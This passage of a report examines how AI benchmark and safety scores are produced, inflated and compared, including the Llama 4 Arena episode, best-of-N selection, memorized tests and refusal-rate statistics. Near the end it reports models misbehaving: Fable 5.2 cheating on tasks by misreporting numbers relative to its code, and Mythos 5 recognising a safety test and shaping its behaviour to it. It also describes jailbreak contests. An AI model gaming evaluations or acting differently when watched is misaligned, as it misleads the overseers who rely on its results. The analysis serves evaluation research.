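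Token counts overstate how much cheap models contribute to developers' revenue. In one week of April 2026, open-weight models handled 48% of the tokens in Borri and colleagues' data but received 15% of the money. A developer that wants revenue still has good reason to compete near the top, where customers pay more per token.

Even customers who use cheaper models consider more than price. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that a model with a 10% lower price was used only about 0.5–0.7% more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about $2 per million tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash about 15 cents, but both were among the most heavily used models.

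Demirer and colleagues found a much stronger response to price. A 10% lower price was associated with about 11% more use. But they compared companies that run the same open-weight model, so a customer who switches between them gets the same model for less money. The result is also uncertain, because Borri and colleagues repeated the comparison with fuller records and found no clear effect of price.

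Users also care about speed. Among companies running the same model, Demirer and colleagues found that a 10% longer wait was associated with about 1% less use. Caoui found that when two models had equal benchmark scores, Arena's voters tended to prefer the one that didn't reason before answering, probably because it replied sooner. Developers therefore face a trade-off, because extra reasoning can raise a model's scores while making it slower and more expensive to use.

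Customers may also stay with a model out of habit. Aubakirova and colleagues followed people who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. About 40% were still active five months later, a much higher share than among people who started later. The researchers argue that these models were the first to do certain jobs well enough, so customers built them into their software and then had little reason to switch. If so, even a short lead can be valuable. But the researchers couldn't read the requests, so they couldn't check what jobs the models were doing, and early customers may have been more committed from the start.

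Many customers try several models without relying on all of them. In Borri and colleagues' data, the average account used more than five models, and 70% of accounts used models from at least two companies. By mid-2025, nearly half of firms on Azure used more than one model in a given month, but most of these did over 90% of their work with one. Demirer and colleagues conclude that firms were mainly experimenting.

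A high score may persuade customers to try a developer's models but not to keep using them. Borri and colleagues tracked new accounts at five leading developers. Depending on the developer, 41% to 58% of accounts used its models again within twelve weeks, but only 6.4% (Meta) to 12.8% (Anthropic) were still active in the twelfth week.

### Do investors reward high scores?

Borri and colleagues also studied what happened to share prices after 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI between April 2024 and March 2026. They counted an American company as more exposed to AI if its share price had tended to rise, relative to the market, in weeks when AI use on OpenRouter grew quickly. They compared the most exposed fifth of companies with the least exposed fifth.

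From the day of a release to the fifth trading day after it, the most exposed companies did better by 1.73% on average. The difference fell to 0.93% after the researchers adjusted for features that often make shares move together, such as company size, profitability and whether the share price had been rising.

The smaller figure is uncertain because it is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a loose standard that chance alone would meet about one time in ten. Two other common adjustments, which don't account for whether a share had already been rising, gave differences of about 0.7% that weren't significant even at that level. After 36 releases by less prominent developers, the difference was 0.98% before adjustment and 0.25% after full adjustment.

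These figures measure reactions to whole releases rather than to scores alone. The list of 29 includes GPT-4o, which was cheaper and faster as well as more capable, and a Llama model from Meta that was notable mainly for its efficiency. Investors could have been responding to any of these features.

Also, most of the companies whose shares rose had not released the models. The most exposed company in the S&P 500 was AppLovin, which sells advertising software, and the travel company Expedia was also near the top. The chipmaker AMD was near the bottom. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares at the time. A developer therefore can't use the 1.73% to estimate how much its own value would rise if it released a better model, let alone if it achieved a better score.

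Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares two releases by Chinese developers that scored close to the best American models. One was R1, which DeepSeek published on January 20, 2025. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 for the preview version of o1. Share prices moved mainly between January 24 and 27, after news of R1's popularity and outside analyses of the model had spread. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by 17%.

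According to market commentary cited by Taboga, investors worried about DeepSeek's claim to have trained the model cheaply because it suggested that AI companies might need fewer chips. The scores mattered too, since a cheap but weak model would have been much less of a threat, but they had been public for days before most of the fall in share prices.

The other release was Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, in July 2026. It came third on the Artificial Analysis index with 57 points, and Moonshot charged much more for it than DeepSeek had for R1. The S&P 500 fell by 1.5% in each episode, but different companies had the largest losses:

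| Company | Change around R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Change around Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | -17.0% | -4.6% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | -4.2% | -6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | -0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | -1.3% |
| MiniMax | No figure | -17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | No figure | -35.1% |

Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was the highest-scoring open-weight model on the index until Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared, so Zhipu's fall comes closest to showing what losing a top rank might cost. But Kimi K3 was also a strong rival product, which could have hurt Zhipu regardless of the index. Alibaba and Tencent make open-weight models too but lost very little, which Taboga attributes to their other businesses, existing customers and ways to distribute their models.

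Taboga warns against attributing any of these changes to a release. In July 2026, companies were reporting their earnings, investors were reassessing chipmakers, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again.

Moonshot appears to have done well. Within days it was reportedly planning to sell shares in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $30 billion. It also had to temporarily stop accepting new subscribers because it couldn't serve them all. Investors could see both the demand for the model and its position on the index, so the valuation doesn't show which mattered more.

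### Press attention and recruits

A top rank gives reporters a simple story, as Franzen's headline about Gemini 4 Carbon shows. But Fradkin observes that new models get a lot of media attention in general, so it is hard to know how much a top score adds. A release by Google or OpenAI would be news even if the model came second. DeepSeek R1 became a major financial story because of its low cost, even though its scores only roughly matched those of o1.

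The argument about recruits is that talented researchers want to work where the best models are made, and use high scores to judge where that is. This is plausible, but a successful developer can also offer higher pay, valuable shares and more computing power. If applications rose after a launch, it would therefore be hard to tell whether the score was the reason.

### The trade in rankings

Developers' spending also suggests that they care how their models compare. Arena's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) grew from about $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million in June 2026. Investors have valued the company at $1.7 billion.

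Arena's paid evaluations and its private tests of some unreleased models can help a developer choose between versions or find out what people dislike about an answer. They would be useful even if Arena published no rankings, so its revenue isn't a direct measure of what a high rank is worth. However, Caoui notes that the ranks often appear in developers' launch announcements and promotional material, and cites Google and xAI as examples.

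Critics see a conflict of interest, because Arena earns money from the companies it ranks. Arena could favour a customer without changing any votes, because it decides how often each model appears, which models it tests privately and who receives data from past votes. Caoui cites research suggesting that unequal access to these data may help some large developers. Private testing can also help a developer raise its rank by letting it try many versions and publish only the best.

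Arena has a strong reason to protect its reputation, since a rank that people believed was for sale would be useless in an advertisement. This should discourage obvious favouritism, but it does less to prevent small advantages for regular customers, which outsiders would find hard to detect.

Andreessen Horowitz helped to fund Arena's $100 million first investment round. Two of the firm's staff also wrote *State of AI* with OpenRouter. The study advises investors to watch how many customers stay with a model, and its conclusion favours data on actual use over changes in leaderboard positions.

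## How do developers make headline scores look higher?

A developer can raise a headline score without inventing numbers. It can test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. It can give its own model better prompts or more attempts than rival models, or train that model on data that includes the test. It can also choose which tests and rivals to show. Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, describes outright fraud as rare and finds that specific claims about benchmark scores are almost always correct. The broader claims companies base on those scores are much less reliable.

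### The Llama 4 episode

Meta released two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, on April 5, 2025. Near the top of its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta reported that an "experimental chat version" of Maverick had a rating of 1417 on Arena, enough for second place. But the downloadable Maverick was a different model, and testers soon noticed that it didn't behave like the one on the leaderboard.

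Arena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the rating. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons. It fell from second to fifth when Arena adjusted the ratings for features such as length and layout. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. The drop in rank exaggerates the drop in quality, because many models on the leaderboard had nearly the same rating.

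Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta's post used the words "experimental chat version", but a reader couldn't tell from them that Meta was releasing a different version.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained its models on test sets and blamed the models' uneven quality on services that were still setting them up. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was on bad terms with the company by then, but the Arena rating is a clear example of what he described. His account is compatible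 with Al-Dahle's denial, since a company can choose a different model for each test without training any of them on the answers.

### What did The Leaderboard Illusion find?

At the end of April 2025, a few weeks after Llama 4 launched, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private model versions on Arena in the run-up to the launch. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena, and they began the study because they thought Arena was showing one of those models too rarely.

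The researchers combined records of about 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they also collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site in early 2025 and recorded how the anonymous models answered when asked to identify themselves. Google had ten private models on the main leaderboard in that period, and Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for images. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories.

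Arena also showed some companies' models to voters much more often than other companies' models. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of all comparisons, while the highest figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%. These appearances are valuable because a developer that runs its own model for Arena sees every request the model receives. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

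To find out how much such data help, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same length of time, each with a different share of Arena data in its training mix. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
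| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell slightly. The models had become better at handling the kind of request Arena's users send, without becoming more knowledgeable. Some requests also recur, and about 7% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

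The study's last criticism is about models that Arena stopped showing. Arena listed 47 models as retired, but 205 of the 243 had almost disappeared from new comparisons, including 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones. Arena's rating formula can rank two models that were never compared directly, but it assumes that testing conditions stay the same. Over the years, voters have asked for more mathematics, more coding and more languages other than English. In a simulation with four models, Singh and colleagues changed the mix of tasks and removed one model halfway through. The final ranking differed from the one they got when all four stayed in.

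### How much does picking the best version add?

Singh and colleagues ran a trial with their own models because they had no access to the scores of other companies' private models. They entered two identical copies of one Cohere model under different names. One was rated 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. In a second trial, two slightly different versions of a larger model were rated 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

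Arena correctly objected that the margins of error overlap, so the difference between the identical copies' scores could be due to chance. But a developer can exploit chance by publishing only the higher of two noisy ratings, which tends to be too high.

The size of this effect is easy to estimate in a simple case. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions, and each measured rating has a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two thirds of the ratings fall within 10 points of the truth. (The margins in the trial with identical copies, about 20 points either way, suggest roughly this much noise.) Any single rating then has a 2.28% chance of coming out at least 20 points too high. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is

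1 - (1 - 0.0228)^27 = 0.46

On average, the best of 27 such ratings is about two standard deviations above the truth, or 20 points. Arena's formula turns that into a predicted win rate against an equally good rival:

1/(1 + 10^(-20/400)) = 0.53

The developer's model would therefore appear to win 53% of the time when it really wins 50%, which could move it up several places on a crowded leaderboard. Most of the benefit comes from the first few extra versions. The expected error is about 6 points with two versions, 15 with ten and 22 with fifty.

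We can't infer from this how much Meta gained, because its 27 versions presumably differed from each other. Testing different versions also helps a developer find one that voters like better, and that part of the gain isn't luck. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation with versions of varying quality, but they give two inconsistent results, a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from twenty in another.

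### Arena's reply and its new rules

Arena rejected the simulation because the result depends on how much the versions vary, a number the researchers chose themselves. Arena estimated that a developer that tested 50 versions with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points. That fits the arithmetic above if the standard deviation is 5 points instead of 10, so the disagreement is largely about how noisy the ratings are. Arena added that the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in after release.

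Arena also denied having a secret policy. It had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, and any developer could submit as many versions of a model as Arena had room to test. In 2025 it had tested nine for Cohere, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Arena also pointed out that the training experiment used ArenaHard, which has a fixed set of questions and an AI judge, so a gain there might not carry over to human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings closely match Arena's, but nobody has shown that the same training would double a model's win rate on Arena.

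Arena also defended private testing in general. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it said it is "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. This argument is reasonable if Arena's votes are a good guide to what users need, but weaker if voters reward emoticons.

Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was disappointed that Arena ignored the practice of picking the best of many versions in its first response. He wanted each top score to include a note on how many versions the developer had tested and how those versions had scored.

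Arena has since changed some of its rules. According to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a rating from votes collected before release now counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that wants a rating to appear before the official release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model Arena tested. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it. These rules would have caught the Llama 4 substitution. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

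Developers may still test several versions in private and withdraw the ones they don't like. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit how many private versions each developer can test at a time, to three, for example. New votes remove the luck from a rating, but perhaps only after the launch, when reporters have already written about the preliminary rating.

### Better prompts and more attempts

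The wording of the prompt can also change the score. Models often do better on exams if the prompt tells them to reason step by step before answering. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it reported an MMLU score of 88.7% with step-by-step prompting and compared that score with those of other models tested without such prompting. Under the same conditions as those models, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. Claude 3 Opus scored 86.8%, so GPT-4o's lead was 0.4 points instead of 1.9. Chan credits OpenAI with mentioning its own prompting in the caption, but notes that the caption didn't make clear that the other models were tested without it.

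Google had made a bigger change to the test the year before. In *Introducing Gemini*, it announced that Gemini Ultra was the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU, with a score of 90.0%. Its product page compared this with 86.4% for GPT-4, and Google noted that the earlier models' tests had used different prompting techniques. In *Gemini vs. GPT4*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, patrickvonplaten compared the published figures and found that when both models had five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 still scored 86.4% but Gemini Ultra scored only 83.7%.

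Gemini reached 90.0% by attempting each question several times, for example 8 or 32. *Gemini 1.0*, on Mowshowitz's blog TheZvi, quotes the method from Google's technical report. The model wrote out its reasoning in each attempt and gave the most common answer if enough attempts agreed. Otherwise it gave the answer it would have given without writing out its reasoning.

Suppose a question has two plausible answers and a model picks the right one 60% of the time. If the model answers five times and the majority decides, it is right 68% of the time. A model that is right 40% of the time drops to 32%. Voting therefore raises the score on questions that a model gets right more often than wrong.

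A developer can openly report scores that combine many attempts. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* charts the o1 model's scores on one attempt as solid bars and its scores from a majority vote of 64 attempts as shaded areas, so readers can see that the solid bars are the results they are likely to get. Customers who wanted the shaded result would have to pay for 64 answers.

With AI agents, even more depends on the setup. An agent works through a harness, the software that gives a model its tools, instructions, time limit and chances to retry. Epoch AI judges that this software affects scores on SWE-bench Verified as much as the model's own ability does. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI released models in the same week, and Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared their tables. The same models had very different scores in different companies'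 launches:

| Test and model | Score in Anthropic's launch | Score in Meta's launch |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer), Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench (business tasks), Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

The differences don't always favor the company that publishes the scores. On AutomationBench, Meta reported far higher scores for both rivals' models than Anthropic did, though the two companies may have used different versions of the test. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had the highest launch score, 75.4%, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 the lowest, 67.4%. Nobody had tested the four new models under the same conditions, so a reader who concluded from these scores that Meta had the best coding model could be wrong.

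Marie thinks it is fine to quote a rival's published score if the source is clear and the conditions match. The comparison is unfair when a company runs its own model with the newest harness and the most reasoning but takes its rivals' results from older or less generous tests.

### Tests the model has already seen

In the best-documented recent case of training data containing the test, OpenAI found that leading models had memorized parts of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. Gemini 3 Flash could recite details of one task and its solution when given only the task's ID number. Developers may not have trained on the test deliberately, since the problems come from public software projects that many of them use for training.

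Memorized answers were already a concern with older benchmarks. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two popular sets of coding problems. They found that models performed better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Part of the gap may be because common problems are easier.

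A model can also find the answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* (2026) reported that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from a project's record of past changes.

Developers now acknowledge the problem in footnotes. In April 2026 OpenAI put an asterisk beside GPT-5.5's score on SWE-Bench Pro and noted that labs had seen evidence of memorization. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it disclosed that its own checks had flagged some problems in three versions of SWE-bench. Ganhotra criticises both companies for still publishing the scores.

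### Choosing the tests and the rivals

A company can also leave out the tests its model does badly on. OpenAI's post for GPT-4o included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3. Chan suspects that GPT-4o scored lower than Claude on some of the missing four, but can't confirm it.

Comparing a new model with an outdated rival can make even a real lead look much bigger. Anthropic's Claude 3 post compared Opus with the March 2023 version of GPT-4, although OpenAI had since released stronger versions. The later GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which Chan could find scores for both. Anthropic had mentioned higher GPT-4 scores in a footnote, and Chan still thought Opus was slightly better in practice.

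Private benchmarks give a developer the most freedom. At the GPT-5.5 launch, OpenAI reported 73.1% on its Expert-SWE (Internal) test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no scores for other companies' models and didn't describe how it had made or checked the test. Ganhotra also lists an internal coding test from Anthropic and one from the coding company Cursor. Keeping a test private protects it from ending up in training data, but it also means outsiders can't check the result.

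Charts can make small differences look large by starting the axis above zero. GPT-4o's reported 88.7% is about 2% higher than Claude 3 Opus's 86.8%, so bars drawn from zero would be almost the same height. If the axis started at 85%, GPT-4o's bar would be about twice as tall as Claude 3 Opus's.

### Why do the scores still persuade people?

Benchmark scores do contain information about model quality. Caoui's analysis of Arena votes found that people tend to prefer models with higher benchmark scores, even when they can't see the scores. Chan considers a large gap good evidence that one model is better, but sees little meaning in differences of less than one percentage point when all the models already do well.

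Another reason is that the best check, trying several models on one's own work, takes time, money and some skill, whereas a launch table is free. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers at large companies, in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. An executive who sees only the score in a sales presentation won't see the footnote about memorization.

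Developers also have little reason to be the first to stop. A company that published only its strictest results would look worse than rivals that didn't, and customers might not realise why. These tests have no ready replacement either. *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (Lambert, 2026) argues that developers know much more about how to raise scores than anyone knows about how to build meaningful tests for the best models. Willison relays AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's suggestion to rank models by their use on OpenRouter, where customers have a reason to choose well. But one very large customer could distort that ranking by switching models.

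### What would happen to a safety score in the headline?

If safety scores won customers, developers would have the same reasons to inflate them as they have to inflate capability scores. Suppose 27 versions of a model each comply with 5% of harmful requests, and the developer tests each version on its own random sample of 1,000 such requests. Chance alone would make the best version appear to comply with about 3.6%. The developer could release that version and advertise a safety improvement that didn't exist.

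Prompting would also affect the score. Anthropic could accurately quote either 58% or 96% for Claude Fable 5's handling of conversations about suicide and self-harm, depending on whether the model had the app's instructions, and a marketing department would prefer the higher score.

More attempts usually make a model look more capable, but they also give an attacker more chances, so a developer would have an incentive to report safety results for a single attempt. If a jailbreak works 2% of the time, someone who tries it 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, but a developer could advertise the 2% figure instead.

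Developers already make choices of this kind about safety results. In its Llama 4 post, Meta reported that the model showed a strong political lean about as often as xAI's Grok. Meta named no other rival and didn't say which questions it had asked. Chan criticises an OpenAI study of whether GPT-4 helped people plan biological attacks. OpenAI treated the five stages of the task as separate tests, which required a stricter statistical standard, and reported no significant effect. Chan argues that the stages belonged together and that their combined effect was significant. The stricter standard is a normal precaution when researchers run several tests, so OpenAI may have chosen it in good faith. But it also makes a significant effect harder to find, and in a safety study like this one, finding no effect makes the product look better.

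An inflated safety score would probably also go unnoticed for longer than an inflated capability score. People noticed the Llama 4 substitution within days because they could use the downloadable model and see that it wrote differently. Hardly anyone who uses a chatbot for ordinary work would notice that it complied with 5% of harmful requests instead of 3.6%.

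## Why are safety results hard to compare between rival models?

A buyer can't easily use safety results to choose between two companies' models, even if both companies report them honestly. Developers usually write their own safety tests, decide what counts as harm, and run the tests on their own models. Leading models also handle most harmful requests correctly, so the difference between two of them is often smaller than the measurement error.

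### Different tests for different companies

In its card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reports that the model, without extra instructions, gave a harmless response to 96.94% of harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from a month earlier, covers eight kinds of forbidden content, and the model's scores range from 70.3% for gore to 95.7% for help with nonviolent crime. OpenAI built its test around cases that its earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use, so the lower scores don't show that GPT-5.5 Instant is less safe than Fable 5.

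Running Fable 5 on OpenAI's test wouldn't be an entirely fair comparison, because OpenAI picked prompts that had caused trouble for its own models. Another company's model might have just as many weaknesses, but different ones, and the test would miss some of them. A fair test would need hard cases from both companies.

The companies may also disagree about what counts as a failure. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build AI safety benchmarks and heard that even specialists struggle to agree on what is harmful. One needed several group discussions and rounds of labelling before mental health experts agreed closely enough. Another saw disagreement as part of the subject, since people in different parts of the world have different stereotypes.

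Developers also change their tests between launches. For Fable 5, Anthropic replaced its prompts about violence with a set that puts more weight on planning and logistics, such as choosing weapons or avoiding detection. OpenAI merged its tests for hate and harassment. Both companies rescored their older models and warned that the new scores may differ from the published ones, so a figure from last year's card may not be comparable even with the same company's figure this year.

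Developers keep some safety tests private, as they do with some coding tests, so outsiders can't run them on a rival's model. One benchmark builder told Li and colleagues that a prompt is only valid until somebody shares it. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, notes in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that some of the card's headline results depend on internal methods, large computing budgets or settings that ordinary customers can't use. Simula found similar practices across the industry, and thought Anthropic gave more information on model comparisons than OpenAI and Google.

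A developer that compares a new model only with its own earlier models can also miss a slow decline. On OpenAI's test of sexual content involving minors, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 92.4%, and the next three versions scored 90.8%, 84.5% and 81.0%. OpenAI tested only the last drop for statistical significance and found it wasn't significant, so it called the new model comparable to its predecessor. The score fell more than 11 points over the whole series. Some of that may be chance, but OpenAI doesn't report a significance test for the total drop.

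### Why did OpenAI make its tests harder?

OpenAI used to report standard tests for harmful content, but they became largely saturated, as MMLU had. It then introduced Production Benchmarks, which are based on difficult conversations from real use.

The GPT-5.5 Instant card still has some tests on which every model does well. On hateful requests that combined text and images, four OpenAI models scored between 97.9% and 99.2%. On the harder text-only test for hate, the same four models scored between 82.7% and 92.3%. The tests use different kinds of requests, so they aren't strictly comparable, but OpenAI's engineers can learn much more from the wider spread.

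A harder safety test is less useful to OpenAI's marketing department, because a company that adopts one has to publish lower scores while a rival that keeps an easy test can continue to report 99%. Capability benchmarks also get harder, but several companies usually move to the same new one, so a low score can still be the best in the table. Fable 5's 29.3% on the hardest part of FrontierCode looked good because GPT-5.5 scored 5.7%.

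### How big does a difference have to be?

Suppose two models each receive the same 1,000 harmful prompts. One refuses 99.2% of them and the other 99.5%, so they fail 8 times and 5 times. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the difference, is about

√(0.992 × 0.008/1,000 + 0.995 × 0.005/1,000) = 0.0036

or 0.36 percentage points. The gap between the models is only 0.3 points. By the usual rule, a gap should be about twice its standard error before anyone treats it as real, and it would take roughly 5,500 prompts per model for a gap of 0.3 points to pass.

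Capability gaps are often much larger. On SWE-Bench Pro, Anthropic's card gives 80.3% for Mythos 5, 80% for Fable 5 and 69.2% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic doesn't state how many tasks it used, but the public set has 731. With that many, the standard error of the difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 is

√(0.803 × 0.197/731 + 0.692 × 0.308/731) = 0.023

or 2.3 points, and the gap of 11.1 points is nearly five times as large. It would be more than three times the standard error even with only 300 tasks. This calculation deals only with chance and can't correct for broken tasks.

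A test of 1,000 prompts may be too small to detect the difference between refusal rates of 99.2% and 99.5%, but that difference could still matter to society. If a million people each sent a harmful request, the model with the lower refusal rate would help 3,000 more of them.

A larger test can find such differences. Anthropic's test of harmful requests has error margins of only about 0.1 to 0.2 points, which requires thousands of answers. Without extra instructions, the older and smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 97.71%, and its lead over Fable 5 is clearly larger than those margins. But with the instructions in Anthropic's app, Fable 5 moved ahead, scoring 98.51% to Sonnet 4.6's 98.29%. So even with a precise measurement, a customer may not know which model is safer in a particular product.

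Small tests can make large changes look unimportant. OpenAI's score for hate fell from 90.4% with GPT-5.3 Instant to 82.7% with GPT-5.5 Instant, and the fall wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, but the scores would fit a set of 52, with 47 and then 43 correct. OpenAI's statistical test looks only at prompts that one model passed and the other failed. In the clearest possible case, the new model would have failed four prompts that the old one passed, and passed none that the old one failed. If the models were equally good, each of those four prompts could have gone either way, like a coin toss. The chance of all four going the same way is

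2 × (1/2)^4 = 0.125

or one in eight, well above the usual limit of one in twenty. A test of that size could not have confirmed a fall of nearly eight points.

Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. If a model fails none of 1,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, because

(1 - 0.003)^1,000 = 0.05

and so a model with that failure rate would get through 1,000 trials without failing about one time in twenty.

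### Ratings in place of scores

For the most dangerous capabilities, developers often report which category a model falls into. Anthropic uses CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI rates models "High" or "Critical" under its own rules. Each company uses its categories to help decide which safeguards a model needs. Because the companies define these categories differently, a buyer can't match one company's rating to another's.

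Models in the same category can also differ a lot. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate from Anthropic's biology exercise that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the participants' reports without Mythos 5.2. The estimate for the earlier Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days, but neither model reached CB-2.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 Instant as "High" in cybersecurity because of how it performed at very high reasoning effort, although customers get the model at low effort. This is a cautious way to choose safeguards, but customers learn little from the rating about the product they will use.

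A rating can also change for reasons that have little to do with the new model's test results. In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. For the same launch, Anthropic tested whether a version of the model without safeguards could run an influence campaign. The result was in the range for a higher risk category, but Anthropic classed it as "inconclusive" because the test seemed saturated and its targets were simulated people.

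### Can AI models grade each other?

Safety tests produce far more text than people can read, so developers often use an AI model as the grader. For example, OpenAI uses a model with web access to check GPT-5.5 Instant's answers for factual errors. A coding test can run the code, but a safety grader has to judge whether an answer gave meaningful help to a criminal, and two graders may disagree.

The choice of grader affects model rankings more on some safety tests than on others. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study of safety tests for AI agents, compared graders using a rank correlation, which is +1 if two rankings are in the same order, 0 if they are unrelated, and -1 if one is the reverse of the other. On two tests, a second grader ranked the models almost identically to the first, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.98. The correlation was 0.69 on another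 test, where the original grader scored how much of each harmful task the model completed and Google's Gemini judged refusals.

An AI grader can also catch something that a person misses. When a grader flagged Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating on some tasks, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) at first suspected grading errors. A closer look showed that the numbers the model reported using differed slightly from those in its code.

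Graders that follow a checklist can reward long answers, because these have more chances to mention the right points. OpenAI now adjusts for this on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for doctors and other clinicians. It deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.5 Instant's answers had an average length of 2,775 characters, so its score became

40.7 - 1.47 × (2,775 - 2,000)/500 = 38.4

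Two companies could run the same public test but report scores calculated under different rules, one adjusted and the other not, so a buyer couldn't compare them directly.

### How hard did the attackers try?

A claim that nobody broke a model's safeguards depends on who tried and for how long. For example, outside hackers spent about 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak in a public contest, but they were attacking Opus 4.8, with cybersecurity safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. Two of their roughly 100,000 attempts succeeded, each on a single task. All 2,000 attempts in a private contest on Fable 5 itself failed. Anthropic notes that the participants couldn't use highly automated attacks or go back a step after the safeguards blocked them.

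Anthropic could truthfully describe Fable 5's safeguards as unbroken in 2,000 attempts, 95% effective, or partly broken within hours, depending on which test it cited. Its own automated attacker, given up to 400 turns, got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7. The UK AI Security Institute needed only a few hours to get Fable 5 to answer single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a long one.

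The institute warned that the time it spent testing Fable 5 does not measure how the model compares with others. Its testers had little time and had to adapt their methods to a new kind of task. If a rival's model withstood a week of testing, it might have stronger safeguards, or its testers might have been less effective.

A weak attack can also make most models look equally good. Wang and colleagues tried a well-known role-play prompt on 22 models, and 11 of them refused every harmful request. When they averaged the results from three jailbreaks, no model had a perfect score and they could rank all 22.

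### What happens when a model notices the test?

Models can often detect that they are being tested. In one Anthropic test, Mythos 5 found a prescription for ten times the normal dose of a blood thinner, queued for automatic dispensing. Its reasoning described the situation as a "classic agentic safety test" and considered what behaviour the test would count as correct. The model then decided to alert someone without changing the prescription. That may be the right choice, but it doesn't establish what the model would do in a real hospital.

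Anthropic checked whether Claude Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested was connected to its behaviour in automated tests. An AI investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and another model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's awareness of the test was connected to a specific choice it made, so transcripts in which it noticed the test but did nothing differently don't count. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts met this criterion, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

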